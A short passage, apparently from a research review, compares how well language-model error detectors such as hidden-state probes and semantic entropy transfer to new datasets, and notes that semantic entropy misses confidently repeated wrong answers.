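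Some detectors transfer better to new datasets. *DRIFT* (2026) reports strong results for a detector trained on one of four datasets and tested on the others. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on exam questions than probes trained on those questions. But nobody has a reliable way to predict which detectors will transfer.

Semantic entropy has an advantage on new questions because it needs no labelled examples of right and wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained on hidden states, which got worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. On both new and familiar questions, semantic entropy can miss an error if the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, because the model then looks certain.
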